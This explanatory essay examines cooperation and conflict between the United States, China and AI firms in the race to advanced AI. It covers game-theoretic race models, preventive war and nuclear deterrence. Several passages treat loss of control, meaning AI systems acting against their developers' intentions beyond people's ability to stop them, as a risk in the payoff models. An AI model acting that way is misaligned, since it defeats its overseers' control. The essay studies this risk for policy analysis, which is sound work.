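# Cooperation and conflict in the transition to advanced AI

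## What separates cooperative from conflictual approaches?

Advanced AI means AI that performs at or above human level across most cognitive work. Writers usually distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be roughly at human level, from superintelligence, which would be far above it. Governments and companies working toward such systems have broadly three ways of dealing with one another. They can try to build them first, hold rivals back with threats, or agree on limits and perhaps share the results. The choice is hard because the transition risks both war and accidents with the technology itself, and a step that lowers one risk can raise the other.

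The United States and China are the main actors. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) judge the United States and its allies best placed to build superintelligence, since a project of that size needs laboratories, data centres and chip plants, but they think China may be able to compete. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do most of the building on the American side, so firms compete with each other while the states do too. Smaller states matter when they have something the United States and China need, as Taiwan does with its large share of the world's advanced chip production. Whoever is ahead in AI capability is the leader and anyone behind is a laggard, so a company can be a laggard even if its country leads.

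### What the actors fear

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers three fears together: that a rival will pull ahead, that the race will end in war, and that people will lose control of the AI.

The fear of being overtaken comes from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. A government that believes AI will confer one has reason to treat second place as defeat. Companies have a milder version of this fear, because the first firm to market can tie up scarce hardware, data and talent, and can win customers who later find it hard to switch. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) assume at least a moderate first-mover advantage, but concede that it may not exist and that latecomers often gain by copying.

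A decisive advantage for one side threatens the others, and that can lead to war. A laggard that sees the leader nearing such an advantage may consider a preventive attack, which means striking a rival now because it will probably be stronger later. The leader could promise never to use its AI for domination, but nothing would make it keep its word once it had the advantage. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one side will later have reason to break it.

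Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people can no longer stop. This fear is unusual because no state gains if a rival's system escapes, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and much of the hope for cooperation rests on that fact. Katzke and Futerman add a danger inside the winning country, where whoever commanded a superintelligence might no longer be constrained by courts, elections and legislatures. If such a group made its rule practically permanent, this would be lock-in, a term that also covers one set of values becoming impossible to dislodge.

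The first of these fears is a reason to speed up, and the third is a reason to delay. The second depends on the same belief as the first, that superintelligence would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman's central argument is that the more decisive it would be, the more a country wants to have it first, and the more reason its nuclear-armed rivals have to stop that country. Katzke and Futerman grant the premise to those who want to race, without trying to prove it, and ask what else follows.

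### From dominance to a shared project

A country taking the most conflictual approach relies for its safety on what it can do to its rivals, while one taking the most cooperative approach relies on what its rivals have agreed to, preferably with some means of checking. Six positions along this range follow, starting with the most conflictual.

- Racing for dominance means developing AI as fast as possible, mainly in order to be ahead, and US President Donald Trump gives the reason in four words: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"
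- A lead held by allied democracies has the same urgency but a coalition as its owner, and in 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted such a coalition to reach "robust military superiority" through AI.
- Deterrence by threatened sabotage, which Dan Hendrycks proposed in 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, would have each power ready to disable any rival project aimed at superintelligence, by covert sabotage or cyberattack first and by missiles only as a last resort.
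- Parallel restraint without a treaty asks each country to do its own safety work, share what it learns and avoid provoking the other, a course that Rendall and colleagues recommend to Washington alongside joint efforts.
- A verified agreement puts the restraint in writing and adds verification, meaning checks that parties are keeping to it without anyone having to trust them, and Katzke and Futerman want one that rules out superintelligence projects.
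- A joint or shared project would pool the most advanced work in a single international body, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium that Jason Hausenloy proposed with two colleagues in 2023.

Restraint varies in strength. Pacing means slowing or pausing development so that safety work can keep up, while a moratorium is an agreed halt to building AI above a stated level. Cooperative arrangements also vary in how inclusive they are. An inclusive arrangement gives many parties, including those behind in AI development, a share in the control or benefits of advanced AI. A treaty between the United States and China could be cooperative but give other governments no share in either.

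The list is ordered by how hostile each approach is, not by how fast AI would advance under it. Deterrence is the clearest example of the difference. It relies on threats but would slow everyone down if it worked, so *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) does not count it as racing.

Few people hold any of these positions in a pure form. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays supplied much of the case for an American push, wanted the United States to build a healthy lead partly so that it could use some of the extra months for safety work at the critical moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would let this happen without responding. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a different mixture, in which deterrence provides time and cooperation makes that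 time more useful, though they admit that the threats might undermine the cooperation. A country can also try to keep a general technological edge over China without racing to build superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman describe that as the dominant view in American politics when they wrote.

Companies routinely combine cooperative and conflictual approaches. Askell and colleagues consider a firm cooperative if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level on the understanding that others will do the same. The firm can still compete over everything else.

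### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Much of the disagreement is over which of two simple games the rivals are playing. In both, each of two players must either hold back or race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the first as the game that advocates of racing have in mind. In each cell, player A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
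| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone.

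A small change in the payoffs gives a different game, for example if the value of mutual restraint rises to 4 and the value of racing alone falls to 3.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A should still race if B races, but A now does best by holding back if B holds back. The game therefore has two equilibria, a good one in which both hold back and a bad one in which both race. Which one they reach depends on what each player expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and AI researchers often call it a trust game or trust dilemma.

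How much trust does it take? Askell and colleagues give the general condition. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's holding back. Write *a* for A's payoff from mutual restraint, *b* for holding back while B races, *c* for racing alone and *d* for mutual racing. Holding back is then rational for A if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

With the numbers in the second table, this becomes 4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back too is greater than two in three. With the numbers in the first table, a one-off prisoner's dilemma, *p* would have to be greater than 2. That is impossible for a probability, so holding back is never A's better choice, however much it trusts B.

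In a trust game, good information about the other side can be enough for cooperation, since each side wants to hold back once it knows that the other is doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government that is certain its rival is holding back still does better by racing, so an agreement must also be enforced with a penalty that lowers the payoff from racing alone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the trust game is the right model, and they revise the payoffs in three steps. They first cut the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race raises the risk of catastrophe for both sides. They then cut racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may never get a decisive advantage. Rivals can steal or sabotage its models, and it may lose control of them itself. Finally, they raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because they expect cooperation and perhaps deterrence to reduce the dangers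 further. Holding back while the other side races is worth 0. With these payoffs, A does better on average by holding back if the chance that B will do the same is above one in three. They warn, however, that the order of the payoffs matters and the exact sizes do not.

The last step matters more than it may seem. After the first two, racing and holding back have equal payoffs against a rival who holds back, but racing is still better against a rival who races, by 1 to 0. A government with even a slight doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. Changing that choice requires the last step, the jump from 3 to 5, which someone who expects agreements to fail could reject while accepting everything the paper says about the dangers of racing.

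Lowering the value of racing alone below 3, the value of mutual restraint, has the same effect. Katzke and Futerman argue for this lower value. They assume that superintelligence would be decisive, but point out that a country racing to build it might be attacked by its rivals, might lose control of the technology, and might damage its own political system by concentrating so much power. If these obstacles are as large as they think, a country can expect less from racing alone than from holding back when its rival does too. Someone who thinks a careful leader could overcome all three would put the value of racing alone back at 4 or higher.

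Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention in a footnote that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, a ranking that neither table shows. If mutual racing fell below 0 in the second table, holding back would be the better choice whatever the other side did, so neither side would need to trust the other. Officials may not rank the outcomes that way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that a future government could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

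Payoffs are not fixed by nature, and Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely:

- more confidence that the other side will cooperate
- a larger gain from mutual cooperation
- a smaller loss for a party whose cooperation goes unreturned
- a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperator
- a larger shared loss if everybody defects

The first is *p* and the other four are the cells of the table, so almost any policy proposal in this field is an attempt to change one or more of the five. Anything that would make a prisoner's dilemma solvable would also solve a trust game, they note, but the reverse does not hold.

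Repeated interaction also helps, because rivals can reward restraint and punish cheating. This can make even a prisoner's dilemma behave like a trust game. But Askell and colleagues caution that if AI progress is very fast, development may look more like a single round than a long series, and there may be no later round in which to punish cheating.

A game with two players and two options each is a great simplification. Real restraint comes in degrees, a firm may neglect safety without deciding to, and the others may have no clear way to tell when someone has stopped cooperating. Formal models of races relax some of these simplifications. The tables are still useful for locating a disagreement, because people who seem to disagree about China's character or America's duty often actually disagree about what one side would get by racing while the other holds back.

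### How the argument developed

Most of these ideas were circulating before there was much of an AI race. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), an essay by Brian Tomasik, he guessed that governments would eventually control the development of general AI, since no competent military would leave it in private hands indefinitely. He argued that hostility between governments would then encourage them to skimp on safety and make them more willing to use AI as a weapon. His remedies were mostly traditional arms control measures, such as stronger international institutions and better verification. He also wondered whether publishing the argument was wise, since a government persuaded that AI was the ultimate arms race might start racing. He judged the risk small because the idea was already in popular films and governments that thought about it decades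 ahead would have time to negotiate.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed collaboration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28*, he expected it to bring more safety, slower progress, less damage from conflict, more sharing of ideas about safety and a fairer division of the results. He thought collaboration was easiest to agree on early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most, but that few people think it important then. For that stage he suggested the basic principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

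Both claims about pace and safety met resistance. Tomasik, in a later addition to his essay, observed that rivals who withhold safety ideas from each other will also withhold capability ideas, so a race might be both less safe and slower, with an unclear net effect. Miles Brundage, in comments that *Superintelligence 28* reproduces, questioned whether safety and capability trade off. Customers may prefer reliable systems, which would give firms a selfish reason to invest in safety.

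In 2019, Askell, Brundage and a colleague, all then at OpenAI, moved the question from states to companies. They treated careless development as a collective action problem, like pollution, in which each firm cuts corners because it expects the others to. Older industries have largely contained such problems through liability, regulation and customers who can judge what they are buying. AI had little of any of these, so the firms themselves would have reason to coordinate. OpenAI had already promised in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

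From 2024 the debate again centred on states, and the case for cooperation became largely a reply to the case for racing. That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman wrote their case for cooperation within weeks. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2025 paper with the payoff tables, now argue that China does not yet appear to be racing toward superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could push it into one. Their argument revives Tomasik's worry about publicity, but there is now less reason than in 2013 to think that decades remain for negotiation.

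## How could AI development lead to war?

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should prefer to settle on those terms without fighting. Leaders may still fight out of anger, or because other people will suffer the harm. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", the political scientist James Fearon asked why even governments that weigh harms and benefits sensibly sometimes go to war.

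In a simple example of the puzzle, two countries, one leading in AI and one lagging, dispute a prize worth 100 to each. A war would cost each side 10, and each would have a 0.5 probability of winning. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each, so both would do at least as well as in war under any split that gives the laggard between 40 and 60. The range is 20 wide because peace saves each side the 10 it would have spent on fighting.

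Fearon found two main ways for such a bargain to fail. The rivals may disagree about who would win because each has private information, meaning knowledge of its own strength or resolve that it cannot credibly share. Or they may agree on the odds but face a commitment problem. He also considered indivisible prizes, such as a throne, but doubted that they explain many wars, since rivals can usually compensate each other with something else. World domination through AI may be harder to divide than most territory.

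### Capabilities that are hard to count

Suppose that two countries are in a dispute over something worth 100, and that each would lose 10 by fighting. Each has secret AI capabilities and believes that it would win with a probability of 0.7, so each values war at 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60. No split of 100 gives both of them 60, so they fight, although at least one of them must be wrong about its chances. Talking may not correct the error, because a weak country has an incentive to claim to be strong, and its rival will discount what it says. Proving a capability can also weaken it, because a country that demonstrates how it can break into its rival's air defences shows the rival what to repair.

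AI makes it even harder for governments to judge their relative strength. They can use satellites to count planes and missile silos, but nobody can count AI that way, and Rendall and colleagues add that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A country could also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Governments may not even be sure of their own strength. The newspaper Al Bayan, in *An Algorithmic Error Could Ignite a War*, reports an estimate that private companies built more than 90 per cent of the leading AI models in 2025, which makes national capabilities harder to measure.

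*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents opposing views on whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states must guess at each other's capabilities and intentions. She argues that a faster and more open race could be safer because states would know sooner how they compared with their rivals. Miles Brundage objects that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also requires rivals to be open while they are competing hard, and the collection's editors doubt that this openness can be relied on.

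Uncertainty does not always lead to war. In a chapter in the same collection, Fearon notes that cyberattacks should make commanders less confident in almost any complex operation, since they cannot be sure that their own systems will work. If both sides have this doubt, it could make war slightly less likely. Uncertainty is dangerous when it makes both sides optimistic.

### A promise that the leader cannot make believable

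Now suppose that the two countries agree on all the facts. They are competing for something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, but both know that AI will soon raise the leader's chance to 0.9. War would then be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to the laggard and 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 to the leader, so the leader would accept no deal that gave the laggard more than 20. Attacking today is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to the laggard on average, which is more than the best deal it can expect later.

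Both countries would still prefer a lasting settlement. If the leader promised the laggard 45 permanently, the leader would keep 55, and each would do better than the 40 it gets from war. But the laggard knows that the leader can demand new terms once it is stronger, so war can follow even if neither country is aggressive or mistaken.

Even a laggard that expects the best possible terms will attack if

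increase in the leader's chance of winning × value of the prize > combined cost of war to both sides.

In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 100 = 40, against a cost of 20. If AI raised the leader's chance only to 0.7, the left side would also be 20, and the best later deal would be worth 40 to the laggard, the same as fighting now. A laggard that expected less than the best deal would attack over a smaller shift. Higher costs make attacking less attractive. If war cost each side 30, attacking now would be worth only 20 to the laggard, while waiting could bring it as much as 40.

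Rendall and colleagues note that historians since Thucydides have seen uneven growth between powers as a cause of war. Economic growth usually takes decades to change who would win a war, but AI might do so much faster through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation helps to build a better one. Unlike a slow shift, a sudden one leaves little time for the rising country to compensate its rival or for the rival to adapt.

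### Would a government really attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), two researchers at the American research organisation RAND, have examined this question most directly. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they developed a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war, applied it to AGI, and considered three scenarios in which pressure to attack might lead to fighting. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also think a country is more likely to start a war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

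The bargaining example helps to explain why the probability could be low, because it shows what an attacker would have to believe. Four judgements matter most in the case of AI:

- **How large will the shift be?** An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage, but Fearon expects nuclear weapons to keep even a much weaker country safe from conquest.
- **How long will it last?** If spies can soon carry the leader's advances to its rivals, as some of the writers whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect, the lead may be too brief to justify a war.
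- **Would an attack stop the rival's programme?** A country could bomb data centres or attack them through computer networks, but experts disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough.
- **What would it cost?** The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with such a rival over activity that looks harmless.

Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since nobody has seen one. Rendall and colleagues think this complacency lowers the risk of preventive war for now. That protection would weaken if a rival's best systems were visibly improving themselves. A government might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, to keep its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan and its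 chip plants more likely to end in war.

A country that already has AGI would be more likely to attack than one that does not, even though the same arithmetic applies to a leader about to lose its advantage and a laggard about to fall behind. A leader with a 0.9 chance of winning values war at 80, but could later hold out for no more than 60 if its rival's own AGI made the odds even again. The leader is probably more likely to attack because it knows that the technology works and may expect it to reduce its losses in an attack, while a laggard would have to attack a strong opponent over a system that does not exist yet.

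This finding complicates Katzke and Futerman's warning that a race invites attacks on the country in front. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the danger of war would continue after somebody won the race, and the winner might start the fighting. Their estimate is a judgement, because there have been no AGI races from which to calculate a frequency.

### Why beliefs matter as much as facts

A government deciding whether to attack has only a forecast of what AI will do, and a false forecast can start a war as easily as a true one, as Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. For example, a government may strike if it believes its rival is about to build an AI system that could disarm a nuclear power, even if such a system is technically impossible.

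The newsletter Import AI draws the same lesson from the RAND research on preventive attack. When it asks whether the AI race makes war more likely, its answer is "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because officials who understand how much AI could change may be better prepared but also more willing to attack. Keeping officials ignorant is a poor solution, because the complacency that discourages preventive war also leads them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

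Some evidence suggests that beliefs affect decisions in this way. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants had to respond to the possibility that China would reach AGI before any American company. Their views on the first-mover advantage influenced how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but could make a crisis with China less stable. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended action against Chinese progress. Participants in an exercise do not have to live with the results, so this is better evidence about how advisers reason than about what a president would do.

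China's beliefs matter just as much. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI projects closely, because American security is probably too weak to keep it out. Beijing's beliefs about American AI should therefore be fairly accurate. But influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. While that doubt lasts, China has less reason to attack. If the doubt turned out to be wrong, Beijing might change its mind suddenly, when the American lead was already large.

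Some of the fear about AGI is avoidable. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger says that "self-induced fears" about AGI make countries behave unpredictably, because each is reacting to its own expectations. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

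### Would AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons should deter war because the destruction would far outweigh almost anything a country could win. This works only if each side could still retaliate after being attacked, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Submarines and mobile missile launchers provide this capability because an enemy cannot expect to find them all. Rendall and colleagues report a worry that advanced AI could locate and destroy them, or make missile defences so good that nothing got through. A country with either ability could attack without fear of retaliation, so its rivals would have reason to act before it gained it.

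Fearon thinks this is unlikely. He follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the US population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can prevail over a stronger opponent. Even an enormous economic boom from AI would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

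To escape this situation, a country would need to destroy its rival's weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon does not see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the strike harder by using decoys and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. A cyberattack on those systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

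Missile defence faces similar problems. Missiles that change course unpredictably can evade it, and large numbers of decoys can overwhelm it. A desperate country could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory. Fearon points to a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields that used drones smuggled deep into Russia.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can know what a superintelligence could not do. They compare the attempt to gorillas pondering how human beings might defeat them. Fearon, however, argues that if analysts may imagine any ability that the laws of physics allow, they can no longer compare policies, because no defence would be good enough. Racing for such powers would not make sense either, since nobody could trust even their own government with them. This is a good reply to people who cite the unknown powers of superintelligence as a reason to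 race, but it does not prove that deterrence would survive.

The other part of Rendall and colleagues' reply is harder to dismiss. Even if neither side comes close to being able to disarm the other, fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 if its enemy strikes first, 80 if it strikes first itself and suffers retaliation, and nothing if neither side strikes. Striking first is the better choice only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 80 per cent. If AI then improves its targeting, and it expects to lose only 50 by striking first, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. Its enemy can work this out, so it has more reason to fear a first strike and is more likely to attack.

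Fearon accepts much of this. He doubts that a leader who thought AI had improved the odds of disarming a rival would plan a surprise attack, but he sees more risk of an attack driven by mutual fear in an intense crisis. He also concedes that the arms build-up needed to restore a secure second strike could be dangerous. He expects AI to do more harm to security by helping terrorists and other small groups acquire weapons of mass destruction.

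A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further, claiming that mutually assured destruction would no longer deter anyone in a winner-takes-all race, because losing sovereignty would seem even worse. In the bargaining example, the prize would then be worth more than what a nuclear war would destroy. Fearon would deny that AI could take sovereignty away from a nuclear-armed country so easily. But a government that believed AI could do so might still act as the commentary predicts.

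Faster warfare would leave less time to discover that such a belief was false. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of military systems, which could tempt governments to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) notes that the leaders of the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should make that decision. Rendall and colleagues are not sure that every nuclear power would follow this rule. The Soviet Union built a system called "dead hand" to automate launch decisions, and a weaker state that was falling further behind might want something similar.

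Keeping a human in charge is not enough if that person relies on faulty AI. Al Bayan, summarising an analysis in the American magazine *The National Interest*, describes a recent case in which an intelligence report produced with the help of AI wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials learned of the error. An enemy could also cause such errors deliberately. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, warns that attacks on military AI systems could undermine strategic stability.

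### What cooperation would have to change

Better information would help most when both sides overestimate their own strength. Brundage suggests that countries could give each other advance notice of major new models, and such measures might persuade two rivals that they cannot both have a 0.7 chance of winning. They would not help when a laggard's fears are justified. In the example where the leader's chance of winning rises to 0.9, both countries know the exact odds and still fight. More openness could even convince a laggard that this is its last opportunity to attack.

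Solving a commitment problem requires some way for the leader to bind itself to its promises. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries. In each period until AGI arrives, they then choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove that it is complying, so it needs domestic oversight before it can make a believable promise. Inspections also become less useful when AGI seems close and little time remains to punish cheating. Rewards and penalties that take effect after AGI arrives might still work, but the leader would be at its strongest by then and might ignore them. Some writers cited by Rendall and colleagues say AGI itself could help states make binding commitments, but a laggard that has to decide before AGI arrives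 cannot count on this.

Countries could reduce the size of the shift in power by slowing AI development or by sharing advances so that the laggard becomes stronger too. They can also partly reduce the shift without any agreement. Fearon wants more secure second-strike forces, and Frelinger and Mueller want AI infrastructure that can withstand attacks, along with defences against new AI weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining this resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, instead of threatening preventive war.

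A leader may still refuse to give up part of its advantage. In the example, the leader could avoid an attack by limiting its future chance of winning to 0.7 and giving the laggard 40, leaving 60 for itself. If it presses on, it gets 40 if the laggard attacks and at least 80 otherwise. Pressing on is therefore the better gamble unless the leader thinks an attack is at least 50% likely. If preventive war is as unlikely as Burdette and Demelash believe, fear of it alone will not make a confident leader hold back.

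## When do rivals race, and when do they hold back?

In a prisoner's dilemma, rivals race whatever they expect of each other, while in a trust game they race only if they expect the other side to. Which game governments and companies are playing depends on how close the race is, how much danger speed adds and how much each would mind losing. Since 2013, researchers have built formal models that calculate payoffs from such factors, but nobody has measured most of them, so the models can't be used to forecast what Washington or Beijing will do. They are more useful for working out which changes would make restraint easier.

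### How rivalry raises the risk of accidents

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the earliest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works as intended with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

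A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who wins when enmity is 0, but when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader wants to be as careful as it can be without losing. If it chooses a safety level *s*, the laggard can do one of two things:

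- It can stay behind and get *s* × (1 − *e*), because the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*.
- It can cut its own safety level to just below *s* − *d*, which puts it in front, and get about *s* − *d*.

The laggard stays behind if *s* × (1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. Safety cannot go above 1, so the leader chooses

safety level = min(1, *d*/*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the risk is 50 per cent, and at 0.2 or below it is zero. Each team's capability and the technology are the same in all these cases, so the risk changes only because of how much the teams mind losing to each other.

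The laggard affects the outcome even though it loses. With an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the laggard's is 0.3, which gives the two teams the same score, and the leader wins ties. If the leader took any more care, it would fall behind. If the teams were equally capable and there were any enmity between them, neither would take precautions.

Teams usually do not know in advance how far apart they will be, so Armstrong and colleagues also average over many possible races. Each team draws its capability at random between zero and some maximum. A high maximum means that ability matters more than risk-taking, and raising the maximum always makes the race safer. They then compare races in which teams know more or less about one another. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster in three example cases.

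| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Going from two teams to five makes the race much more dangerous in this model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. An exception is when teams know only their own capabilities, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

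Less intuitively, ignorance is safest, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead does not know whether cutting corners would win it the race or only add danger. Whether it is safer for teams to know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own, or only their own, depends on enmity, as the first and last rows show. Secrecy can also prevent the trust that an agreement needs, so Armstrong and colleagues do not recommend it without qualification.

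### When losing control is worse than losing the race

With an enmity of 1, a team in this model fears a rival's success as much as a disaster. People who want to halt superintelligence usually think a disaster would be far worse. To reflect their view, the model can value a disaster at −*K* instead of 0. The leader can then choose a safety level of up to *d* × (1 + *K*)/*e* before the laggard tries to overtake. With a lead (*d*) of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 1, raising *K* from 0 to 1 lowers the risk from 80 to 60 per cent, and raising it to 4 removes the risk. Much of the danger in the original model therefore comes from assuming that rivals fear disaster no more than defeat.

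*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) drops this assumption and asks when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. The paper is a May 2026 preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely.

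In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Four variables determine the payoffs:

- **Capability gap:** how far the leader is ahead.
- **Winner's advantage:** how much the loser of a safe race misses out on, from nothing to everything.
- **Cost of losing control:** how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both states. A safe win is worth 1, so a cost of 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
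- **Technological uncertainty:** how easily luck can overcome a lead.

The winning state has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI if it was racing, and no chance if it was pausing. The pause is temporary, and one of the two states still wins eventually.

The 15 per cent is Roussel and colleagues' own judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are around 5 per cent, but in one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes that bad. The surveys covered advanced AI in general, so they do not show how much of the danger comes from racing.

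Take two equally capable states in a contest where the winner gets everything and luck plays a small part. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82 per cent and leaves its rival with 18. With the cost of losing control at 5, the average payoffs are:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.43, 0.08 |
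| A races | 0.08, −0.43 | −0.33, −0.33 |

This is a trust game. Both rivals would race if the harm from losing control were below about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

The results change when one state has a clear lead. The table below compares two equally capable states with a pair in which one leads by 0.2, which gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning if both pause.

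| Cost of losing control | Equal capability | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2.5 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these four outcomes worlds. In "Preemption" both states race, and in "Safe Harmony" both pause. In "Trust" either can happen, depending on what the states expect of each other. In "Subversion" the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard uses the pause to catch up.

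Rivals have more reason to race when they are nearly equal, because extra speed changes the result most when the contest is close. If two states are equal and one pauses, racing raises the other's chance of winning by 32 percentage points. A leader that is 0.2 ahead gains only 9 points, from 88 to 97 per cent, which is not worth a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Once the leader has decided to pause, the laggard no longer risks pausing alone.

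In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a wider gap between very hostile rivals increases the danger, because a government that hates the thought of losing may take desperate risks when it is far behind. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

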